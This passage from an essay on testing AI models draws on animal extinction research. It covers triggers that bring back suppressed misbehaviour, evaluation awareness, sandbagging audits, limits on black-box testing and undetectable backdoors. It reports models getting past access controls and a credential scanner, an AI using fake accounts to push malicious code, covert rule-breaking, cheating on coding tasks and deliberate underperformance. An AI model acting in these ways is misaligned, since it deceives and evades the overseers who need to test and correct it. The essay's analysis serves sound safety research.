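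One remedy is to mix the bad examples with good ones. GPT-4o models trained on such mixtures gave bad answers to a standard set of eight questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. But when instructed to answer in a template that looked like computer code, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave bad answers 22.3 per cent of the time.

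The reminder can be a subject as well as a format. In another training mixture, every fish recipe was poisonous and all the other recipes were safe. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, the trained model gave no bad answers to a question about making money quickly. It gave bad answers 4.3 per cent of the time when the question mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip.

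In the experiment most like extinction, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 10,000 helpful answers. With the code template, the resulting model gave bad answers 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as without it. This was far below the 25 per cent for the model trained on a mixture with 90 per cent insecure code. The later training seems to have weakened the tendency itself, not just narrowed the conditions for it, although the original GPT-4o gave no bad answers with the template.

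Another remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behaviour seem acceptable, then removes it afterwards. This is meant to give the model less reason to behave that way in general. Dubiński and colleagues tested it by training models on answers that matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. In an earlier experiment without inoculation, models trained on such answers gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when the prompt had a certain format. With inoculation, most models did so no more than 1 per cent of the time, but restoring the training instruction, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", raised this to nearly 100 per cent. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate.

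A tester who considered only an instruction's meaning would be unlikely to expect its opposite to act as a trigger. However, the result varied a lot between training runs, and with a different inoculating instruction, only very similar wording acted as a trigger.

In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on examples in which users asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. It gave bad answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the test question mentioned a class, and almost never otherwise. Control models trained on secure code almost never gave bad answers in either case, so the wording of the question was not enough to cause them. GPT-4o showed very little of this effect.

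These experiments are small and artificial, but developers of large models also mix a few bad examples with many good ones, often by accident. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which found that a model misbehaved in some contexts but not others, even after training on human ratings. To find such behaviour, testers should write prompts that resemble the training data, much as Bouton put his rats back in the first box, but outside testers seldom know what that data looked like.

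### Relearning what a model was trained to forget

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a model, such as knowledge of dangerous biology, by a further stage of training called unlearning. One way to check whether this worked is to teach the knowledge again and measure how much faster the model learns it, but it can be unclear whether the new training reveals knowledge the model kept or teaches it afresh. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts and testing it on others that nobody could work out from the first group. For knowledge from the model's original training, this recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the model had before unlearning. The retraining did not contain the tested facts, so the model must have kept most of them.

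Teaching a model knowledge it never acquired takes much longer than restoring knowledge that was suppressed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on text with material on dangerous biology filtered out. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on that material, far more than models given standard unlearning.

Slow relearning does not prove that the knowledge is gone. Rabbits relearned an extinguished eye-blink faster than untrained rabbits learned it. But after many extinction trials, rats can be slower to relearn a fear than they were to learn it, even when other tests show that the original memory survives. Bouton attributes this to what the rats learned during extinction, which keeps interfering as long as the setting reminds them of it. A model that has undergone unlearning might also relearn slowly because something in its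 weights suppresses the old answers. Retraining it in several formats would partly test for this.

### Behaviour that OpenAI first saw in use

Developers can discover an unwanted tendency by letting people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved an Erdős conjecture in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured.

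In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only to Slack, which the company uses for messaging, but the contest rules called for a public submission on GitHub. Software was supposed to block outside access, and earlier models had given up at that point. This model spent an hour finding a weakness in the software, then made the submission. In another case, it disguised a credential to get past an automatic scanner, and said so in its reasoning and in its comments to the user.

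OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before its report.

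OpenAI gives no evidence that earlier training had suppressed this tendency. The tests may just have been too short, since a tendency that appears only after hours of work will not appear in a ten-minute test, however the prompt is worded. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and that training them to remember kept them well behaved for longer.

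### Masked and finkish dispositions

Philosophers have explained how a thing can have a disposition that a fair test doesn't reveal. By the simplest definition, a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to the right stimulus. For example, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck.

C. B. Martin (1994) objected with the example of a live electrical wire. A wire is live if current would flow from it when a conductor touched it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that detects the touch and instantly makes the wire dead. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but touching it will never produce a current. Philosophers now call dispositions finkish if they vanish under the conditions that test them. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor touches it.

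Mark Johnston (1992) described a different failure. A fragile glass with packing inside may survive a fall, but it is still fragile, because the packing only masks the disposition. Alexander Bird (1998) made a similar point about poisons and antidotes. Someone who swallows a poison and then the antidote may live, although the poison is still poisonous. A fink removes the disposition before it can act, while a mask leaves it in place and blocks its effect.

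Fear after a single extinction session fits masking well, because destroying the inhibitory cells brings the fear back. OpenAI's monitor also fits, since it can stop an unwanted action that the model is still inclined to take. The pirate training looks like a mask too, but it is inside the model, and some philosophers hold that only something external can mask a disposition. On their view, the pirate version is no longer disposed to write the hateful reply, though it is easy to change back. This distinction matters little in practice once the weights are public.

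Nothing had blocked or removed the tendency in the models trained on fish recipes. The standard questions didn't mention the sea, so they never supplied the stimulus for it.

Truly finkish cases are rarer. Prompting a model doesn't change its weights, so it can't remove a disposition as Martin's device does. Fine-tuning can, because training a model to find out what it contains may destroy some of it, as happened to some of the gene codes in Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi's study. Fine-tuning can also create the disposition being tested for, like the reversed device. When Kane and colleagues let training change every weight, their control models, which had not shown the bad behaviour, learned it too. Tests on animals are nearly finkish, since each test without food or shock is another extinction trial. But the response usually appears at least once before it fades, so the experimenter can see it.

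### How far the comparison with extinction goes

Bouton's theory is about animals, whose learning differs from model training in ways that matter here. In a rat, separate groups of cells help produce and suppress fear. Further training of a model usually adjusts the same weights that store the old behaviour, and may overwrite that behaviour or leave it intact.

Evolution may also have favoured animals that keep what they have learned. Anselme and Güntürkün compare spontaneous recovery to bumblebees returning to flowers they have emptied, because the nectar comes back. An animal that forgot a food source after finding it empty would miss food when it refilled. This reason would not apply to AI models, since nobody selects them for keeping a behaviour that their developers have penalised.

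A model with fixed weights does not change while nobody is using it, so spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart. Time can affect the model only through its input, such as a date in the prompt, which was the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*.

The animal results can't show whether a particular model has kept a tendency, but they do suggest how to test for it. Renewal suggests repeating the safety tests in the formats and on the subjects of the earlier training data. Reinstatement suggests putting an example of the old behaviour in the prompt and checking whether the model resumes it on a new question. Many models will copy an example, so this test needs a control model that never had the tendency. A signal kept Bouton's animals from relapsing, and the standard instructions that accompanied the safety training may do the same for a model, so developers could also remove those instructions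 and see whether the good behaviour lasts.

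## When the model recognises that it is being tested

Maze experimenters didn't have to worry that a rat would work out what they were looking for, but their own expectations could still affect the results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats and described some as bright and others as dull. The "bright" rats ran better, probably because the students handled them more gently. An experimenter could solve this problem by not telling the students which rats were supposed to be bright.

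Language models are trained on text about testing, including papers on AI evaluation, published test questions and discussions of how models fail them. A model's output may therefore depend on whether a prompt looks like a test, and on what the test seems to be for. Researchers use "evaluation awareness" to mean a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and "sandbagging" to mean deliberate underperformance on a test. Neither term implies that the model has experiences.

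A model's ability to recognise tests weakens some of the designs borrowed from animal research. Blodgett's rats learned nothing about his purpose from the food, but a tester who promises a model a reward for a high score also tells it that it is being scored.

### People who guess the purpose

Martin Orne, a psychiatrist, studied the same problem in people. In 1962 he described trying to find a task so pointless that volunteers would refuse to do it. He gave them 2,000 sheets of additions, took away their watches and told them to keep working until he returned. They were still working when Orne gave up after five and a half hours. Volunteers also kept going for hours when told to tear up each finished sheet and start another. Many had decided it must be a test of endurance.

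Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues from which subjects infer an experiment's purpose. In 1964 he and Karl Scheibe showed that such cues could produce a result by themselves. Two groups of volunteers each spent four hours in the same room. One group first gave a medical history, signed a release form and saw a panic button, while the other was told that they were only controls. The first group showed more of the symptoms that people at the time expected from sensory deprivation.

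Orne's remedies included interviewing subjects afterwards and asking some subjects to fake the effect, without telling the experimenter which. If the experimenter can't pick out the fakers, the behaviour is weak evidence that the effect is real. Orne trusted interviews less because of what he called a "pact of ignorance". Subjects who have guessed the purpose know that saying so will spoil the data, and experimenters would rather not press them. Asking a model whether it knew it was being tested has a similar weakness.

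Most of Orne's volunteers wanted the experiment to succeed. A closer human parallel to sandbagging is someone who gains by failing a test, such as a person claiming compensation for memory loss after an accident.

### Too many wrong answers

Psychologists check such claims with forced-choice tests. Suppose an examiner shows someone 100 pictures, then presents each one beside a new picture and asks which of the two they saw before. A person with no memory of the pictures has to guess, and will get about 50 right, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The probability of getting 35 or fewer right by guessing is

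P = Σₖ C(100, k) / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

with the sum running from k = 0 to 35. Someone who scores 35 therefore probably knows the answers, or at least some of them. A person who remembers 30 of the pictures, deliberately gets those wrong and guesses the other 70 will also score 35 on average.

The 0.002 is the probability that someone who is guessing would score this low, not the probability that this person is honest. An examiner who tested 500 people with complete memory loss would expect about one of them to score 35 or less.

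The test does not detect anyone who fakes with a little care. In the next table, the examiner becomes suspicious at a score of 41 or below, which guessing produces less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Subject | Average score | Chance of scoring 41 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers nothing and guesses | 50 | 4% |
| Remembers 30 pictures, gets them all wrong on purpose, guesses the rest | 35 | 94% |
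| Remembers 10 pictures, gets them all wrong on purpose, guesses the rest | 45 | 23% |
| Remembers everything but answers by tossing a coin | 50 | 4% |
| Remembers everything but gets exactly 40 wrong | 60 | 0% |

Examiners also use tests that look difficult but are so easy that patients with real brain damage get nearly everything right. A score well below those patients' scores is suspicious even if it is above chance. This catches more people, but it requires knowing how honest patients perform.

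A tester can apply the below-chance rule to a model's answers on a multiple-choice test. However, the wrong options in a science exam are written to tempt people who half understand the subject, so an honest but confused model could also score below chance. Pairing each right answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, as in the picture test, reduces this problem. The rule doesn't help with open-ended tasks, such as writing an attack program, because there is no chance level to compare a failed attempt with.

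### Suspicion that models write down

Testers measure voiced suspicion by searching what a model writes, including its reasoning, for remarks about being in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has reported very high rates. Its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article about the findings on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of its runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

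The 96 per cent figure comes from a single test, and a model that considers whether it is being tested may decide that it is not. Such counts also depend on how a model phrases things. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30 per cent more remarks about testing than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in their wording, rather than to a large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

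### Recognition that stays out of the text

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. 凤凰网 reports two other results from AISI that make this more plausible. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving particular content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Spotting a test probably takes much less computation than solving a 40-minute problem, so a model may be able to do it without writing anything down.

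Anthropic checks the model's internal states for signs that it recognises a test without saying so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the procedure used for Mythos 5.2. An AI investigator with tools for reading internal states reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

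The 43 per cent figure is hard to interpret. It leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised the test but made no use of that recognition, so the model may recognise tests more often than the figure suggests. It may also include transcripts in which the model wrote its suspicion down. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

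### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The most direct way to find out whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is to change only the suspicion. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in 2025 by editing models' written reasoning. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights September 25* reports that removing remarks about testing raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. In another comparison, adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent.

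The same study tested a form of training meant to stop covert actions. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that these actions fell from around 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the training also made the models mention testing more often, with o4-mini going from 0.9 to 5.5 per cent of cases. Some of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well only when they recognise a test. Most of it probably doesn't, because 5.5 per cent is too small to explain so large a fall, unless the models also recognised many tests without saying so.

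peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried something simpler. The test was a coding task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and peralice added one line at the start of the prompt to say that it belonged to a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rates were 57 and 53 per cent. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with more safeguards against misuse, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and the before-and-after comparison covers one task.

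OpenAI got a different result with its own agents, which behaved worse in safety tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they studied when comparing responses to warnings, restrictions and obstacles. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct purpose changed its success rate substantially, while a false purpose had the opposite effect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

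This is very close to Orne's idea, since the subject's theory of the experiment mattered more than simply being in one. It may also explain peralice's result. The added line told Fable 5.2 that it was in a benchmark, but also that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about the purpose.

Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. But it also attacked in situations where it said, when asked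 directly, that real people would be harmed. The researchers advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes the situation as simulated in its reasoning.

According to XenoSpectrum, newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is improved training or awareness of the test. A little algebra shows what it would take to settle such a disagreement. Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate b₁ when it suspects a test and b₀ when it doesn't, and that it suspects a test in a share s_T of test runs and s_U of real ones. If nothing else differs between tests and use, then

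rate in use − rate in tests = (s_T − s_U) × (b₀ − b₁)

With peralice's 34 and 7 per cent for b₀ and b₁, AISI's 96 per cent for s_T, and an invented 10 per cent for s_U, the model would misbehave in about 8 per cent of tests and 31 per cent of real tasks. The gap would be zero if the model were equally suspicious in tests and real use, or if suspicion made no difference to its behaviour. Developers and testers usually report the rate of suspicion in tests, which is only one of the four numbers needed to calculate the gap.

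### An attempt to catch models that hold back

Those experiments concern dispositions. For sandbagging, the best test of whether it can be detected is the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran in 2025 with five models. Two were password-locked. Cedar held back on many kinds of task by imitating a much smaller model, and Oak held back only on computer-security challenges. The other three models were honest. Two of them had odd habits that might look suspicious, and the third, Yew, was a copy of the small model with extra layers that did nothing, so that it appeared larger.

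In the first phase, the auditors had 160 hours of work and could not train the models. They read transcripts, by hand and with AI tools, and compared them with transcripts from the small model, which they knew to be honest. They tried worked examples and sixteen other prompts, including Bible verses, to see whether scores jumped. They also tried to get the models to reveal that they were holding back. The auditors' judgements counted as right if they put the probability that a model was holding back at 90 per cent or more for Cedar and Oak, and at 50 per cent or less for the honest models.

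| Model | Holding back? | Auditors' probability, first phase | After they could train the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No, but sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No, but looked larger than it was | 95% | 95% |

They got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Even their correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because they were most suspicious of its answers to a set of reasoning problems on which it wasn't holding back.

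Tossing a coin for each model would get one or none right 19 per cent of the time, so the first score doesn't show that the methods were worse than guessing. They missed Cedar because it made the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model, which nobody found suspicious. A test for below-chance scores would probably have missed Cedar too, since the small model it imitated scored 30 per cent on difficult science questions, where guessing gives 25.

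Honest models also came under suspicion. One AI tool flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 per cent on the science questions as suspicious because it was so close to 50. The auditors suspected Yew because it scored lower than they expected for a model of its apparent size. Prompts raised the scores of honest models as much as those of models that were holding back, and Cedar, which was holding back, improved less than two honest models did. An internal classifier flagged Cedar, but it also responded to double negatives, and the auditors didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

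In an easier practice game, the auditors accused none of the three honest models. They caught one of the two that were underperforming on purpose and moderately suspected the other. Those two had learned to underperform from examples of a model following instructions to do badly, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. Detection therefore depends heavily on how convincingly a model imitates a weaker one.

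### How much sandbagging happens by itself?

The auditing game shows that a developer who wanted to deceive testers could probably do it. It can't show how often a model would sandbag without being trained to, and Taylor and colleagues describe their models as an imperfect stand-in for one that would. They note that a model that reasoned its way to underperforming might be easier to catch, because it would write its plan down, or harder, because it could adapt.

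There is some evidence of sandbagging without that training, but it comes from contrived situations. In 2024 Alexander Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research gave models an arithmetic test and a document stating that high scores would lead the developers to remove the skill. Some models then did worse. The document supplied both the motive and the method, so the experiment is weak evidence about models that receive no such hint.

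Searches for related misbehaviour have mostly found none. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed case in which any of four frontier models sabotaged safety research while working as a coding assistant. Two Claude models often refused such work, but they refused openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that sabotaged work only when it was very unlikely to be caught would pass most such searches.

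Testers can also make tests harder to recognise. AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic working environments. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) discusses using real conversations in place of invented prompts, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) includes simulated deployment among the company's methods. These approaches should work fairly well for common behaviour, such as cheating on coding tasks, but they will work less well for rare and dangerous abilities, because a request to design a pathogen looks like a test however realistic the surroundings.

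Models may also be getting better at recognising tests faster than tests are becoming more realistic. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* notes that Apollo Research cited evaluation awareness as a reason it couldn't properly assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research (2026) has since argued that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with recognition that never appears in the text a model writes.

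The strongest support for the optimists' position would come from matched comparisons like Hsu and Arnesen's, if they showed that models behaved the same in tests and in use even as they became better at telling the two apart. The position would also gain support if auditors began to win games like Taylor and colleagues', against careful imitation and without accusing honest models. Finding no sandbagging in ordinary tests is much weaker support, since successful sandbagging would look the same.

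To support their view, the pessimists need a model that nobody trained to hold back and that scores higher on a dangerous skill when testers reduce its suspicion that it is being tested. Its scores on harmless tasks of similar difficulty should not change, because otherwise the testers may only have removed a distraction. It would be weaker evidence if users soon found a released model to be far more capable than its tests suggested, because better prompts or tools could explain the difference.

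## How much a finite number of tests can rule out

Even a model that never recognised a test could pass thousands of them and then misbehave in use, because no test happened to contain its trigger. If the trigger appears in a fraction e of test inputs, and the testers draw m inputs independently, the chance that they miss it is

P(miss) = (1 − e)ᵐ

If a trigger appears in 1 of every 100,000 inputs, a set of 10,000 tests will miss it about 90 per cent of the time. The last column of the table assumes that the system is used a million times a day and that the trigger is as common in use as in the tests.

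| Share of inputs with the trigger | Chance that 10,000 tests miss it | Tests needed for a 95% chance of meeting it | Appearances per day in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Less than 0.01% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3,000,000 | 1 |

By the same formula, if m tests find nothing, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the trigger's share of such inputs is below about 3/m. After 10,000 clean tests, that is roughly 1 in 3,300. More tests lower this bound but never bring it to zero.

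This assumes that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. But models usually choose their words partly at random, so a tester can use the right prompt and still get a harmless answer. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6 per cent of the requests harmfully. When they randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

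An automatic judge scored the answers. With 10,000 answers per request, a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would wrongly flag 63 per cent of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9 per cent of requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the result. If a model misbehaves only one in every hundred times its trigger appears, testers need a hundred times as many tests as the table shows.

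### Two models with the same test results

A trigger can also be rare in tests but common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers tested it on data with very little snow. A buyer in a snowy region then encounters snow on almost every trip.

In Srivastava's set-up, the trigger appears in at most a fraction e of test inputs and at least a fraction d of inputs in deployment. Without the trigger, the unsafe model's outputs are exactly like a safe model's. Each output has a loss between 0 and 1, with worse outputs having higher losses, and L is the difference in average loss between inputs with and without the trigger. The tester has to estimate the average loss in deployment.

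Suppose e is 1 in 100,000, half the inputs in use contain the trigger, and L is 1. The safe model's average loss in use is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.5. A tester draws 10,000 inputs. About 90 per cent of the time, none of them contains the trigger, so both models produce the same outputs and the tester has to give the same estimate for both. An estimate of 0 is right for the safe model but 0.5 too low for the unsafe one, and an estimate of 0.25 is wrong by 0.25 for both. Any estimate has an average error of at least 0.25 across the two models.

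Srivastava's general bound for a tester who samples at random is

worst-case expected error ≥ (d × L / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

With these numbers the bound is 0.125 × 0.905, or about 0.11. The simple argument above gives a bound twice as large, because one step of Srivastava's proof is looser than it needs to be. An error of 0.11 is large when the two possible answers are 0 and 0.5. With 300,000 tests the bound falls to about 0.006.

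The bound applies to whichever of the two models the tester judges less accurately, regardless of how likely the unsafe one is. Suppose a tester has good reason to put the probability of such a trigger at 1 per cent. After 10,000 clean tests, that probability should fall only to about 0.91 per cent. The tester may be right to think the model is safe, but nearly all of that confidence comes from the reasons for the initial 1 per cent estimate.

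Drawing test inputs from real use would help more here than running more tests. Half of those inputs would carry the trigger, so a set of ten would miss it only about once in a thousand tries. This is a strong argument for testing on real conversations or realistic simulations of them. However, such testing doesn't help with inputs that nobody has sent yet. The year 2024, which was the trigger in *Sleeper Agents*, would rarely have appeared in conversations from 2023.

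### Testers who choose their questions

Real testers don't just sample at random. They follow up odd answers and try inputs that they think might cause trouble. Srivastava also proves a bound for testers who choose each question in light of the earlier answers:

worst-case expected error ≥ (e × L / 4) × (1 − m × e)

This bound has e where the first had d. With the same numbers, it is about 0.000002, some 50,000 times smaller than 0.11. The proof scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so every question, however cleverly chosen, has the same small chance of hitting one. But triggers are then equally rare in use, on average, so the unsafe model does little harm per use. Srivastava acknowledges this and says that the two results address different threats. The paper's abstract says that no black-box evaluator can reliably estimate the risk from such models, which is easy to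 read as a stronger claim.

A small average loss can still matter. If a system were used a million times a day, a trigger in 1 of 100,000 inputs would appear ten times a day, and one appearance might be enough if the output helped somebody make a weapon. But that is a problem of rare events, which the first table already describes, and it doesn't show that a careful tester could miss something that happens in half of all uses.

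Srivastava needs cryptography to get a large gap with a skilled tester. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the trigger is present when f(π) = x. Nobody can feasibly run the function f backwards without a secret key. Whoever controls the setting in which the model is used has the key and can put the trigger in every input, so d is 1. A tester without the key would have to guess, and for strings of n bits each guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding.

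The tester must also be unable to compute f forwards. Otherwise the tester could set off the trigger by picking any π, computing f(π) and entering the two together. The construction therefore needs a secret function inside the model and somebody who deliberately supplies triggers during use. It reasonably describes sabotage by an insider, but not a model that has learned bad behaviour from its training data.

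Srivastava contrasts these limits with a positive result for testers who have an internal classifier that detects the model's hidden switch. It says that

m ≥ 18 / (γ² × r²) × ln(12/η)

samples are enough to estimate the average loss to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η. The classifier's quality, γ, is the share of triggered inputs it recognises plus the share of ordinary inputs it correctly passes, minus 1. If both shares are 90 per cent, γ is 0.8, and an estimate within 0.1 with a 5 per cent chance of failure takes about 15,400 samples from use and as many from the tests.

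The comparison isn't fair to black-box testing, because this tester receives samples from real use, which the others did not, and a classifier of known accuracy. A black-box tester with the same samples could run the model on them and average the output scores. By the inequality Srivastava uses, about 185 samples would be enough. The proof also treats all the test samples as useful for estimating the loss on triggered inputs, although 15,400 samples would have only about a 14 per cent chance of including any trigger. Most of the advantage in this result seems to come from seeing real use rather than from access to the model's internals.

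### Backdoors that nobody can find

Stronger cryptographic results concern backdoors, which are triggers that someone deliberately plants in a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The bank checks the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the company can sell customers a way to change a few digits of the amount they request so that the program always approves the loan.

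One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but infeasible to forge without a secret key. The program checks for a valid signature hidden in the fine details of an application and changes its answer if there is one. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which this program differs from one without the signature check.

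For certain simple training methods, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that can't be detected even with the full program and its training data. The company training the model tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Worst-case arguments of this kind therefore count against inspecting weights as well as against black-box testing.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that labelled training examples are not enough to put such a backdoor into a model. If training on examples can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this training to install a rule that is too hard for any feasible method to learn from examples.

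Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule made a sequence a trigger if the number in one secret position was 512 or more. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and made the sequence a trigger if the remainder after division by 1,024 was 512 or more. With 10,000 triggers in training, the attackers' four language models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders reached 85 to 93 per cent. On the hard rule, both sides stayed at about 50 per cent, no better than chance. The attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

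Kaneko's result assumes a defender who already has examples of triggers, so it doesn't help a tester who has yet to find one. It does suggest that the worst case is less likely to arise naturally, because ordinary training is more like learning from examples than like writing a signature scheme into the weights. However, Kaneko's proof doesn't cover everything that happens in training a large model.

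A defender can also check each input when it arrives instead of ruling out every trigger in advance. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a defender who has the full model and a single input. The defender uses the model's behaviour on random other inputs to predict its output on this one, then compares the prediction with the actual output. This works if the trigger was drawn at random and the model belongs to a class of functions that is easy enough to learn. The paper also shows that no efficient defence exists for a class that contains all reasonably sized circuits, again under cryptographic assumptions.

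### Searching instead of sampling

Optimists about outside testing can reply that trained models rarely confine a behaviour to one exact input. Dubiński and colleagues' fish-recipe models, for example, also misbehaved on other questions about the sea or fishing. If related inputs also trigger a behaviour, raising the share of inputs that do so from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 tests instead of 300,000. This is only a tendency, and one of the same group's triggers was much narrower.

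Testers can also use weak signs of a behaviour to forecast what they have not yet seen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful output, even when it was tiny. They took the ten highest probabilities and extended the trend to larger numbers of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that prompts in deployment come from the same source as the test prompts. It would also miss a behaviour that does not affect the probabilities until the exact trigger appears.

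Guided search depends on such traces too. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that make models write extremely long answers. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then made small changes to these prompts, accepting a change only if the answer stayed above the cut-off length for that group, and repeated this with a higher cut-off. Each completed round narrowed the search to a tenth of the previous group, so they could work out how rare the final prompts were.

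With Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cut-off rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally 20,000. After 3,700 prompts, the estimate was that about 3 in 10,000 random prompts would produce an answer that long. On average, 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one such answer, and 29 per cent of the time they would have produced none. The prompts were strings of tokens chosen with the help of another model, so the estimate doesn't apply to prompts from ordinary users.

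This method works for length because a prompt that produces 2,000 tokens is a step towards one that produces 20,000. Srivastava's unsafe model behaves perfectly until the trigger appears, so all failed prompts look equally bad and there is no best tenth to keep.

Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, calculated how much the information in failed attempts helps a tester find an image classifier's trigger. The tester has a list of possible classifiers, each with its own working trigger, and has to find the trigger for the one in use. They compared two sets of classifiers. The triggers work equally often in both, and each query gets the same overall mix of replies. The sets differ only in which classifiers give which wrong labels.

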